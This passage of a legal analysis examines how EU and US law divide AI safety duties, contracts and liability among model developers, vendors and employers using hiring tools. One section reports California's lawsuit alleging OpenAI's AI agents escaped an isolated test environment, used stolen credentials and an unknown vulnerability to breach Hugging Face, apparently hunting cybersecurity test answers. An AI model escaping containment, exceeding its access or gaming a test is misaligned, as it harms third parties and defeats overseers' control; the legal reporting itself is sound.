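Suppose V builds its tool on company A's general assistant, which runs on D's model. Schnurr's paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels, compares two ways for V to get information about the model. In the direct design, V makes separate agreements with A and D. In the chain design, V asks A, and A asks D.

The wording of Article 25(4) favours direct agreements, because it mentions only the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers. But V may not know who all the suppliers are, and D may not know that V exists. The number of direct agreements also grows quickly. If 50 vendors build hiring tools on A's assistant and A relies on 20 suppliers, each vendor needs 21 agreements, one with A and one with each supplier, for a total of 1,050. A chain needs 50 agreements between the vendors and A and 20 between A and its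 suppliers, or 70 in total.

Schnurr therefore recommends the chain and finds some support for it in one of the Act's recitals, which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". On this reading, V needs agreements only with the companies whose products V itself builds into the system. The chain uses contracts that already exist, and each company asks a supplier it knows. Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with V about the high-risk system. Otherwise, rules meant for hiring tools and medical devices could spread to much of the market for digital services.

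The recommendation has a legal weakness, which the paper partly acknowledges. If only A owes V help, A must get the information from D, but Article 25(4) specifies little of what D owes A, so A would depend on its own contract with D. Read literally, the article makes D a supplier of a model used in V's tool, so D owes V an agreement even if the two have never dealt with each other. The chain is easier to operate, but it replaces V's claim on D with a request from A that D might be free to refuse. Schnurr asks for guidance on how far the duties should pass up the chain.

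A chain can also lose information, a drawback the paper does not discuss. A may shorten D's answer, misunderstand it, or leave out something that would embarrass A. The chain is also slow. If each company needs three working days to pass on a message, a question from V through A to D and back takes 12 working days, or about 16 calendar days, which is longer than V generally has to report a serious incident. It would be better if the contracts let V contact D directly in an emergency and kept the chain for routine documentation.

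CERRE states that Microsoft and the other members that supported the series are not responsible for its contents. The chain would not serve all of these members' interests. With Copilot, for example, Microsoft would often be the company in the middle that has to collect answers for its customers. Limiting duties to direct contracts more clearly suits large suppliers, because it frees them from duties to companies further along the chain.

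### Services that an agent finds during its work

Suppose V turns its tool into an agent. While assessing an applicant, the agent searches the web for a service that converts foreign qualifications into local ones. It finds one and sends the service the name of the applicant's Polish diploma from 1984. The service doesn't recognise diplomas issued before 1990 and returns "no qualification". The agent moves the applicant to the bottom of the list.

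V can't sign a contract directly with a service that the agent has not yet chosen. A chain of contracts through the agent's maker also fails, because the maker has no agreement with the service. If the service has general terms of use, they are unlikely to include a promise of help with the AI Act. The open-source exception doesn't solve the problem either, because web services are often free to use but rarely come with an open-source licence.

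Schnurr's limit to direct contracts would put the service outside Article 25(4), which is sensible because a website's operator can't reasonably owe documentation to every agent that visits. But the limit doesn't solve the problem with the diploma, because V remains responsible for a tool whose result depended on a mistake by a party it has no contract with.

Developers' standard terms leave this risk with the customer too. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers use third-party apps at their own risk and are responsible for what agents do on their behalf. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company is not responsible for third-party features that a customer chooses to use.

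V and the maker of the agent can still agree on things they control. They can restrict the agent to an approved list of services, record every request and answer, and have the agent send the file to a recruiter when a service returns nothing. V can then test the agent by feeding it deliberately wrong answers to see how the ranking changes. An approved list makes the agent less flexible, but it also gives V a known set of companies it could try to make agreements with.

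### What model developers offer now

Developers already regulate hiring tools through their conditions of use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The policy allows customers to screen and rank job candidates under two conditions. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it, and the customer must ensure that candidates are clearly told that AI is used. If E's recruiters read only the top 100 of 1,000 applications, E would probably break the first condition, because nobody reviews the other 900 before the rejections go out.

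OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in employment without human review. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* similarly prohibits automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in areas such as employment, unless a human supervises them. OpenAI also bans evaluating or classifying people by their "personal traits", including profiling. Read broadly, that ban would rule out any tool that ranks applicants, even though a separate OpenAI rule accepts employment decisions with human review. V would do well to get OpenAI's interpretation in writing before building on its model.

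Such conditions could affect a developer's duty under Article 25(4). Schnurr would let suppliers avoid the duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses, unless their conduct or the circumstances show that they knew of such a use and accepted it. A developer that sets conditions for ranking job candidates could hardly argue that it had ruled out that use.

Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit their use, including whether a person should review them. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement made customers "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy and appropriateness. This is reasonable, because V is the right company to test a hiring tool, but other terms may restrict its tests. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, and Anthropic requires prior authorisation for deliberate attempts to get around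 its safeguards. V can surely run sample applications through its own tool, but it should ask for permission before testing whether a cleverly worded CV can trick the model into giving a high score.

V may also not hear about changes that affect its tests. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to notify customers of an update only if it materially reduced the service's functionality. A new model that works better on average but worse for older applicants would probably not require notice.

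### Who pays under the standard terms

Anthropic's terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's 2025 agreement used the same 12-month limit, with exceptions including gross negligence and wilful misconduct. According to an automatically generated summary on ConductAtlas, the January 2026 version kept the limit.

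Suppose V pays D €2,000 a month on these terms and has to pay €10,000 to each of 50 rejected applicants because of a bias that came from D's model. V could recover at most €24,000 of its €500,000 loss from D, or 4.8%, and D might argue that it owes nothing because the contract excludes indirect losses. The price of a model has little to do with the harm it can cause, so V bears almost the entire loss when it puts a cheap model to a sensitive use.

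The limit doesn't apply to *indemnities*, which are promises to bear the cost of an outsider's claim against the other party. However, the developers' main indemnities cover only intellectual property claims, not claims of age discrimination. Anthropic protects paying customers against claims that their authorised use of the service or its outputs infringes intellectual property rights, and OpenAI makes a similar promise to customers that build on its models.

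Customers promise indemnities too. V would have to protect Anthropic against claims about V's data or about use that breaks certain rules, including the usage policy. If E rejected applicants without any human review and one of them sued Anthropic, V could therefore have to pay for E's conduct. V would not have to pay to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own violation of law. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was broader, covering any claim related to the customer's application. On its face, V would have to pay if an applicant sued OpenAI over the hiring tool, even if the bias came from OpenAI's training data. Colorado's new law voids such a term where it makes V cover OpenAI's own discriminatory conduct.

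### Bargaining power

Standard terms reflect bargaining power. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, but a customer needs Anthropic's signature to change them. An earlier Anthropic policy update applied the requirements for high-risk uses only to outputs shown to consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy has no such limit, so a vendor that sells only to employers may have acquired new duties without any negotiation.

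Some customers get special terms. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for certain government customers, and OpenAI may grant exceptions to individual partners. V is more likely to have to accept the published text. It could threaten to move to another developer, but once its tool is on the market, the threat is weak because V would have to test the tool again and might need a new conformity assessment.

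Schnurr sees a market incentive in V's favour, because vendors of high-risk systems will prefer suppliers that help them comply. Many are already asking their suppliers for clarity. But the paper warns that unequal power and information may keep the parties from agreeing on everything, and that voluntary cooperation may fail when a serious incident occurs, so it suggests that regulators add mechanisms for such cases. The published terms support the warning. They regulate the customer's use in detail, but the main text of Anthropic's terms, for example, contains no promise of the information that V will need under the AI Act. Unless another document supplies it, V and its developer will have to add a supplier agreement before the high-risk rules apply.

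### Terms for the hiring tool

The table outlines what V would need from D and what it would then owe E. The time limits are only examples.

| Subject | What V needs from D | What V owes E |
|---|---|---|
| Information before use | Known weak points, data checks and test results that matter for hiring | Instructions, results for different age groups and the range of cut-offs tested |
| Testing | Permission to try to mislead the model, and D's own test questions where possible | Help with checking E's shortlists |
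| Changes to the model | 60 days' notice, with the old version available in the meantime | Notice and new test results before the switch |
| Incidents | A reply within three days, preserved logs, and warnings about faults that other customers find | An immediate warning and a contact who can advise E whether to stop using the tool |
| Applicants' requests | Logs, and access to the old version for rerunning an application | Reasons for a rank in time for E to reply within a month |
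| Losses | A limit on compensation that reflects the possible harm, not only the fees | Compensation for faults in the tool, including faults that came from D |

D should send some of this information without being asked, and the rest on request. Schnurr calls these methods push and pull. D has to announce updates and newly discovered faults, because V can't ask about a weakness it has never heard of. D can't predict which details V will need to explain one applicant's rank, so V has to request those. If D considers its test results too sensitive to share, an independent tester could examine them and confirm to V that they cover what V needs to know.

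V also needs E to promise that it will report its cut-off and, where the law allows E to collect them, its shortlisting rates by age, and that a recruiter will review applications the tool ranks low. The recruiter's review protects V too, because V answers to D when V's customers break D's conditions of use.

V is most exposed in the row on losses. If V promises E full compensation but can recover only 12 months' fees from D, V has in effect insured E against D's mistakes. V can lower its own liability limit, which passes the risk to E, or buy insurance and raise its price. It should also negotiate a way out of its contract with D. OpenAI's 2025 agreement made minimum spending commitments non-cancellable in most cases, so a vendor that stopped using a model because of bias might have had to keep paying for it.

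If D refuses all of this, V can still test the tool, record every input and output, and rerun the same sample applications each week to detect unannounced changes to the model. But it can't reconstruct D's logs or inspect D's training data. If V can't meet its duties without those logs or that data, it needs a different model.

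## Fines and damages against a company that lacked control

A contract can determine who ultimately bears a loss, but not whom a regulator or an injured person pursues first. They may well choose the company that is easiest to reach, even if it could not have prevented the breach. The German authority did this in the fan-page case, and the dispute went on for more than three years after the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in 2018 that the page's operator was a joint controller with Facebook.

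### The page operator as the easier target

The operator, Wirtschaftsakademie, argued that the authority should have acted against Facebook instead. The region's higher administrative court ended the case with a judgment stating that Wirtschaftsakademie could not change the page's technical set-up or object to the collection of visitors' data (OVG Schleswig, 2021).

The CJEU had already held that the German authority could assess Facebook's processing itself and act against the operator without first asking the Irish authority to intervene. In September 2019 Germany's Federal Administrative Court confirmed the authority's choice to act against the operator rather than Facebook (BVerwG, 2019). According to *Handlungsrahmen Soziale Medien* (2020), guidance from the data protection authority of Rhineland-Palatinate, the ruling allows an authority to act against the operator if running the page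 involves breaches of data protection law. The authority need not pursue Facebook instead, because Facebook's unwillingness to cooperate made that route uncertain legally and in practice.

This reasoning makes most sense for an order to stop. The authority had told the operator to deactivate the page or face a €5,000 penalty payment, and the operator could deactivate it without help. An authority could likewise order E to stop ranking applicants with V's tool, but ordering E to repair the model would be pointless because only D could remove a bias in it.

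The Federal Administrative Court sent the case back to the court in Schleswig, where the operator lost in November 2021, ten years after the order. The court split the costs equally between the operator and Facebook, which had joined the case on the operator's side. An order against one operator does not affect Facebook's processing on other pages, so it puts pressure on Facebook only if many operators leave or threaten to.

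In 2023 Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) tried the same approach against the government's own Facebook page, ordering the Federal Press Office to stop running it within four weeks (BfDI, 2023). The Cologne Administrative Court annulled the order in July 2025 (BfDI, *Judgment issued in fan pages case*). The court concluded that only Meta, Facebook's owner, must obtain consent for the cookies and that the government does not share responsibility for the data processing (MLex, *German government press office can continue using Facebook Fan Page, court rules*, 2025).

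The commissioner appealed to the higher administrative court in Münster to get a final ruling on when public bodies may use social networks, according to BfDI's *Fan page proceedings go into the next round* (2025). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

The 2019 ruling lets an authority choose among the parties responsible for a breach, but the Cologne court held that the press office was not one of them. The BfDI notes that later CJEU judgments have consolidated and expanded the joint responsibility of platforms and page operators. That makes the Cologne ruling vulnerable on appeal. However, the CJEU relied in 2018 on the fact that the operator had set parameters for the statistics, so the press office would have a better argument if it had set none.

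### Fault before a fine

An authority can order a controller to stop without proving fault, but the CJEU held in two judgments of 5 December 2023 that a fine under the GDPR requires an intentional or negligent infringement. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, a large German landlord was contesting a fine of about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. The other case concerned the Lithuanian Covid app. The health centre had been fined €12,000 and the app's developer €3,000.

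A controller is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct infringed the GDPR, even if it did not know that it was breaking a rule. The authority does not have to identify the employee responsible or show that the managers knew. A controller may also be fined for what a processor does on its behalf, unless the processor used the data for its own purposes, departed from the agreed arrangements, or acted in a way to which the controller could not reasonably have agreed.

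Suppose D replaces its model without telling anyone, and the new version marks down older applicants. It would be hard to justify fining E for the first week's rankings. If E still hasn't looked at its shortlists six months later, it is largely to blame for not knowing about the problem. An authority could also fine E immediately for failures unrelated to D, such as starting to use the tool without a required impact assessment.

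The order against the German press office relied on this kind of reasoning. The BfDI found that the office had negligently breached its duty of accountability, which requires a controller to be able to show that it complies with the GDPR. A page operator can't rewrite Facebook's software, but it can ask for evidence of compliance and close its page if it gets none. German law exempts public authorities from GDPR fines, so even if the Cologne court had upheld the order, the office would not have faced the fine that a private company could have received.

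Each controller pays only its own fine, and the authority must take that controller's degree of responsibility into account. The maximum for breaching the basic principles is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching most organisational duties is half that.

### One loss and three companies

Compensation works differently, because a company with a small share of the fault may have to pay the others' shares too. Suppose the rejected applicant sues E under Article 82 of the GDPR, and the court puts the loss at €10,000. The applicant must prove an infringement, actual damage and a causal link between them. Distress can count as damage, but the CJEU has held that an infringement alone is not enough.

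The burden of proof then shifts to E, which avoids liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The CJEU applied this rule to Bulgaria's tax agency after hackers stole the data of millions of people, and held that the hackers' involvement did not by itself excuse the agency. E would similarly have to prove that it was not responsible for a bias that came from D. An employer that used an office recruitment tool for warehouse jobs, and set the cut-off itself, could hardly prove that.

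If several controllers or processors are involved in the same processing and each is responsible for the damage, each owes the applicant the entire €10,000 (*joint and several liability*). If all the companies are in the same proceedings, the court may divide the sum between them, but only if the applicant still receives full compensation. A company that has paid the full sum can recover the others' shares from them (*recourse*).

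Suppose a court would assign 30% of the responsibility to E, 50% to V and 20% to D. E pays the applicant €10,000 and claims €5,000 from V and €2,000 from D. The table shows how much of this €7,000 E recovers in different circumstances.

| What happens to V and D | E recovers | E bears |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay | €7,000 | €3,000 |
| D is beyond reach, V pays its own share | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| V is insolvent, D pays only its own share | €2,000 | €8,000 |
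| V is insolvent, E and D split V's share in proportion to their own | €4,000 | €6,000 |
| V is insolvent and D is beyond reach | Nothing | €10,000 |

The GDPR does not specify who pays an insolvent company's share. German civil law, for example, generally divides it among the remaining debtors. Under that rule, E and D would split V's €5,000 three to two, so D would pay €4,000 in total. No one can collect the judgment from D if, for instance, D has no assets in the EU and its home country's courts will not enforce the judgment.

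The applicant is compensated in every row, and E bears the risk that its suppliers will not be around to reimburse it. Placing this risk on the employer is easier to justify for a large company than for a shop with ten staff, but the GDPR applies the same rule to both.

The calculation also assumes that V and D are liable under the GDPR, which is far from certain. If V is E's processor, it is liable only if it broke a processor's duties or ignored E's lawful instructions. If V runs D's model on its own computers, D probably has no role in the ranking. E might then have no recourse under the GDPR, and would need a contract claim against V or a claim against D under national law. The applicant would also have nobody else to sue under the GDPR if E went bankrupt.

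If D is liable, E may be better placed than V to recover money from D. D's contract with V may limit compensation to 12 months' fees, in which case V would have to persuade a court that the limit does not cover this kind of claim. E never signed that contract, and its right of recourse comes from the GDPR.

### Defective software

The applicant could also consider product liability law, which does not require proof of fault. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. The 1985 directive still applies to older products. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

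The directive is meant for cases like the hospital with four connected AI systems. Suppose the ward system raises its alarm too late and a patient suffers brain damage. If the ward system is defective, its manufacturer is liable. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer built the component in or agreed to its use, so the patient could have a claim against the developer of a model inside the ward system. Each is liable to the patient for the full compensation. The hospital does not become liable under the directive merely by using the system, although it may be liable for negligent treatment.

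A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after it is sold, and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. The last factor matters when one system's scores trigger another's alarms.

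A patient would find it difficult to prove a defect inside a model. A court can therefore order the company to disclose evidence. It must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm the patient suffered. It can also presume a defect, a causal link between the defect and the harm, or both, if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely.

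The directive ties liability quite closely to control over the product. A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. That defence fails if the defect comes from an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A component maker is not liable if the defect is due to the design of the larger product or to the manufacturer's instructions. But the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the fault lay in the component, so a vendor like V would be liable to the patient for a model it could not inspect.

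Under the directive, a company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it or puts it into service. If the hospital did this to the ward system, it could escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part its modification did not affect. Article 25 of the AI Act has no such exemption. The original manufacturer can also remain liable under the directive for a defect that was there from the start.

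No contract term can limit or exclude liability towards the injured person, so the developer's 12-month limit would not affect the patient. It might still reduce what the ward system's manufacturer recovers from the developer afterwards, because national law governs recourse between companies. A manufacturer can also agree in advance to waive recourse against a small company or microenterprise that made a software component. Small suppliers will want such a waiver, and a larger manufacturer is more likely to afford it.

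None of this helps the applicant, because the directive covers only certain kinds of harm:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The directive's recitals state that purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability, so the directive does not cover a lost job opportunity. An applicant who developed diagnosed depression could try to claim for that, but would have to show that a defect in the tool caused it.

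The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped the applicant more. It covered claims under national law for harm caused through fault, and did not limit them to injury and damage to property or data. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

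That leaves the applicant with the GDPR, ordinary national liability rules and discrimination law. Under EU discrimination law, once the applicant establishes facts that suggest age discrimination, E must prove that there was none. This burden falls on E as the employer, but V and D may have most of the evidence E would need.

### Who can fine whom under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, which authority can fine a company depends on whether the company provides a model, or provides or uses a system. According to European Parliament Research, the Act's penalty rules began to apply in August 2025, except for fines on model providers, which followed a year later. The table gives the main limits. In each row, the maximum is the higher figure for large companies and the lower figure for small and medium-sized companies fined by national authorities.

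| Company and breach | Who can fine it | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| D, for breaking the rules on models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| V, for breaking a provider's duties | National authority | €15 million or 3% |
| E, for breaking a deployer's duties | National authority | €15 million or 3% |
| Any of them, for using AI in a way the Act bans | National authority | €35 million or 7% |
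| Any of them, for misleading an authority | National authority | €7.5 million or 1% |

If V has an annual turnover of €40 million and counts as a medium-sized company, its fine for breaking a provider's duties can't exceed €1.2 million. E, with a turnover of €2 billion, could face up to €60 million for breaking a deployer's duties, although V built the tool. Any fine must still be proportionate, and the authority must consider each company's degree of responsibility.

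Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from D, evaluate the model or have independent experts do so, and require D to correct a breach. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. D can be fined for breaking its own duties as a model provider, but not for every bad result in a customer's product. If D had left known limitations out of the documentation it owed V, it would have breached those duties. A mild preference for younger applicants would probably not be a breach.

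The Commission can fine a model provider such as D only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. For V and E, the Act lists intent and negligence only among the factors that authorities must consider when they set a fine. Read literally, the Act would therefore let a national authority fine V even if V was not at fault. A court may well reject that reading. The GDPR also lists intent and negligence among its factors, and in *Deutsche Wohnen* the CJEU relied partly on that list when it concluded that a fine requires fault.

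The Act as adopted in 2024 does not include the Article 25 duty to make a supplier agreement among the duties that carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3%. Member states can set penalties for other breaches, so the penalty D risks by refusing to sign may depend on the country.

An investigation can involve both authorities. Suppose a national authority examines V's tool and suspects that the bias comes from D's model, but D will not provide the necessary information. The authority can ask the AI Office to obtain it, and the AI Office has up to 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents complicate this division of jurisdiction further and could delay intervention. An agent's action may depend on its model, the software around it and the tools a customer has connected, so it may be unclear at first which authority should handle the case.

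### A vendor sued as the employers' agent

American courts are considering whether a company in V's position can be liable for discrimination in hiring. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in California in 2023. He alleged that its screening tools had discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied for more than a hundred jobs.

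Mobley was not seeking a job at Workday itself, so he needed a reason why employment law should apply to it. Federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024, as Blycha and colleagues note, the court let Mobley proceed with the claim that Workday had acted as its customers' agent. On this theory, an employer that hands the screening of applicants to a vendor also passes on the duty not to discriminate. The court did not find that Workday had discriminated.

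In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim against Workday. In June 2026 Lin again refused to dismiss claims against the company, according to Sellers (2026), *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The plaintiffs also want to bring race, sex, age and disability claims on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants.

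Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings Workday made on 10 November. In one, the company opposes the proposed classes, which it estimates could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It argues that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. On this argument, whether Workday acted as an agent would depend on the employer and the job. Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim.

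This defence resembles that of the German credit agency SCHUFA, which also said its customers made the decisions. It is stronger in a group claim, where the plaintiffs need common evidence about hundreds of employers. Workday makes a weaker argument when it points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so this comparison reveals little without each age group's success rate.

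That may be impossible to establish from the present evidence. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged do not include it. If a vendor never records ages, bias may be harder for the vendor to detect and for the people alleging it to prove. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If the age group is broken up, its members may have to sue separately, and few would find that worthwhile.

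### California's case against OpenAI

OpenAI's position differs from the fan-page operator's because OpenAI developed the models, ran the tests and chose the safeguards itself. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI nevertheless lost control of its AI agents. The state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026.

The case concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI has said that its AI escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI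 over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published detailed reports, including independent ones, and strengthened its safeguards.

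The two sides are likely to argue about what OpenAI could have foreseen. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Blycha and colleagues argue that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it would happen, so a company can't excuse itself by saying that its agent was unpredictable. This general argument would help the state. OpenAI's point about other labs could help it show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but if every major lab knew of the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to call the attack a surprise.

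The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, restitution of money obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each person misled. The case is at its earliest stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

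## Whether shared control is a good rule for dividing safety duties

The German fan-page operator was a joint controller even though it could not change Facebook's software. That looks harsh, but the case law behind it allows several companies to be held responsible for one operation at the same time, which the AI Act mostly does not.

The argument for copying the GDPR's rule is an analogy. Under that rule, a company answers only for the operations whose purposes and means it helped to decide. AI systems have a similar structure. D shapes the model, V shapes the ranking and E shapes the shortlist, and all three affect whether an older applicant gets an interview. Safety law could therefore also give each company duties for the stages it actually influences, instead of assigning duties based on whose name is on the product.

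In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes allocating duties by four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The CJEU's test covers control and, because a controller must have its own purpose, something like benefit. It leaves out whether a company could foresee the harm or had the means to prevent it. Both factors matter more for safety than for deciding who controls a set of data.

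### Deciding a purpose and reducing a risk

In both data protection and AI, several organisations can influence an outcome at different stages. Facebook wrote the Like button and the shop embedded it, much as D trains a model and V builds on it. An organisation can also affect an outcome it never sees, as the Finnish religious community did with its members' notes. A rule that assigned duties only to those with access to the data or the model's weights would excuse organisations whose influence is real but indirect.

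Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, welcome the CJEU's recognition that a chain can have several controllers, but they doubt that the GDPR's roles fit AI services. The customer is usually the controller and the AI company its processor, so the AI company is legally subordinate. In practice, though, the AI company controls the technology, offers take-it-or-leave-it terms and largely determines what the customer's product can do. Joint controllers also have to agree on a division of duties, and Cobbe and colleagues find it unclear how joint control can work between companies that don't know of each other. This could happen with V and a web service that its agent finds during its work.

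A more basic difficulty is that the CJEU's test identifies companies that help decide a purpose, whereas safety law needs to identify companies that can reduce a risk, and these are often different companies. D may have no purpose of its own in E's ranking, and so may not be a joint controller, yet only D can remove a bias from its model. A cloud host can cut off access to a dangerous model without having decided anything about its use. Conversely, the page operator met the test because it helped decide a purpose, but it could not reduce the risk.

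Product safety law also relies on one company to vouch for the whole product before it is sold, because parts that pass their own tests may fail in combination, as in the hospital with four connected systems. The GDPR has less need for one company to do this, since it generally doesn't require anyone to approve a product before sale.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act assumed that each system had one provider and one user. Engler and Renda (2022) found in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that this didn't match the market, where they identified seven typical arrangements. In one, a contractor builds a fraud-detection system for a bank. The bank becomes the provider of a system it may not fully understand, while the contractor does not have a provider's duties. The final Act still allows this result.

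Engler and Renda suggested discouraging high-risk systems that reach a general-purpose model through its developer's interface, because the provider can't fully observe or control such a system. That would solve the problem of divided knowledge by keeping V from building on a closed model. Legislators instead allowed these arrangements and required suppliers to help.

### How responsibility gets lost between companies

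Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company can't see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often nothing further. This particularly affects risk assessment, because an assessor has to know both how someone built the technology and how someone else will use it, and often no company knows both. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI companies check their customers' identities and plans, as banks do, but they expect this to reveal only one or two steps of the chain.

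Their paper is conceptual and has no dataset. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) offers evidence of how people in these chains think. It draws on interviews with 27 people who work on AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. Most interviews lasted an hour. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they usually saw preventing it as a job for someone elsewhere in the chain.

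One participant compared his work to making a machine that produces pipe, which a buyer then uses for gun barrels. An engineer who assembled translation demos from existing components didn't expect anyone to check them for bias, and thought "final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service. The technical lead of a company that made virtual-reality software for defence customers was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users. If everyone in a supply chain reasons like this, a bias can pass from the first company to the last without anyone examining it.

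Widder and Nafus recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, and all but one of the participants were men, so the study can't show how common these attitudes are. It also predates the rush to build products on large language models. More importantly, the participants were discussing questions in responsible-AI guidelines, not legal duties. The interviews are good evidence that engineers pass responsibility along when nobody has assigned it to them, but not that companies would neglect a legal duty because another company also had one.

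More recent studies have found similar problems in language-model supply chains. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 71 practitioners and concluded that companies may misjudge how far they can rely on one another, especially when they know little about the chain or depend on a more powerful partner. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues describe a "nobody's fault" environment, in which it is hard to find where a failure began or who could repair it because companies keep few robust records across the chain.

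Sharing duties would address only part of this. Gaps between organisations are only one of the 20 themes into which *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the conditions that prevent accountability for AI. Others, such as the opacity of the systems, would remain even if a single company did everything. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also reports relatively little empirical documentation of the relationships between organisations in these chains. The interviews make it credible that responsibility gets lost, but they do not show how often this leaves a fault unrepaired.

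### Hacker and Holweg's shared compliance

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, published in December 2025, contains the most detailed proposal for dividing duties over a modified model. Hacker and Holweg note that every output depends on both the original model and the customer's changes to it. They therefore want the developer to test the original in general conditions and the customer to test the adapted version in its intended setting, an approach they call federated compliance.

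Their approach needs a test for when a modification is substantial. Treating every fine-tuning as substantial until the fine-tuner proves otherwise would overwhelm small companies. Relying on computing power alone, as the one-third threshold does, would miss modifications that use little computing power but have large effects. Hacker and Holweg point to research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task unexpectedly makes it behave badly on unrelated ones.

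They propose keeping the threshold and adding a *consequence scan*, a structured review of how a change could harm anyone affected by it. The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and detectable they are. Either a large amount of computing or a major new risk can make a modification substantial. Training on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the scan, but training on a source with a known bias would not. The test also covers some changes that leave the model's weights unchanged. For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would be insubstantial, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might be substantial.

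V's fine-tuning is far below the computing threshold, but under this approach V would still be the provider of the modified model if V's examples reflected a bias against older applicants, because a competent scan would find a serious risk of age discrimination. Hacker and Holweg base the approach partly on an analogy with Article 25, and they accept that only the CJEU can settle whether current law supports it.

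For future legislation, they propose replacing the choice between a provider's full duties and none with two tracks. A company that makes a substantial change would have to evaluate its risks before release, in proportion to the change. A company that makes a minor change would do the scan, document the result and remain subject to ordinary liability law.

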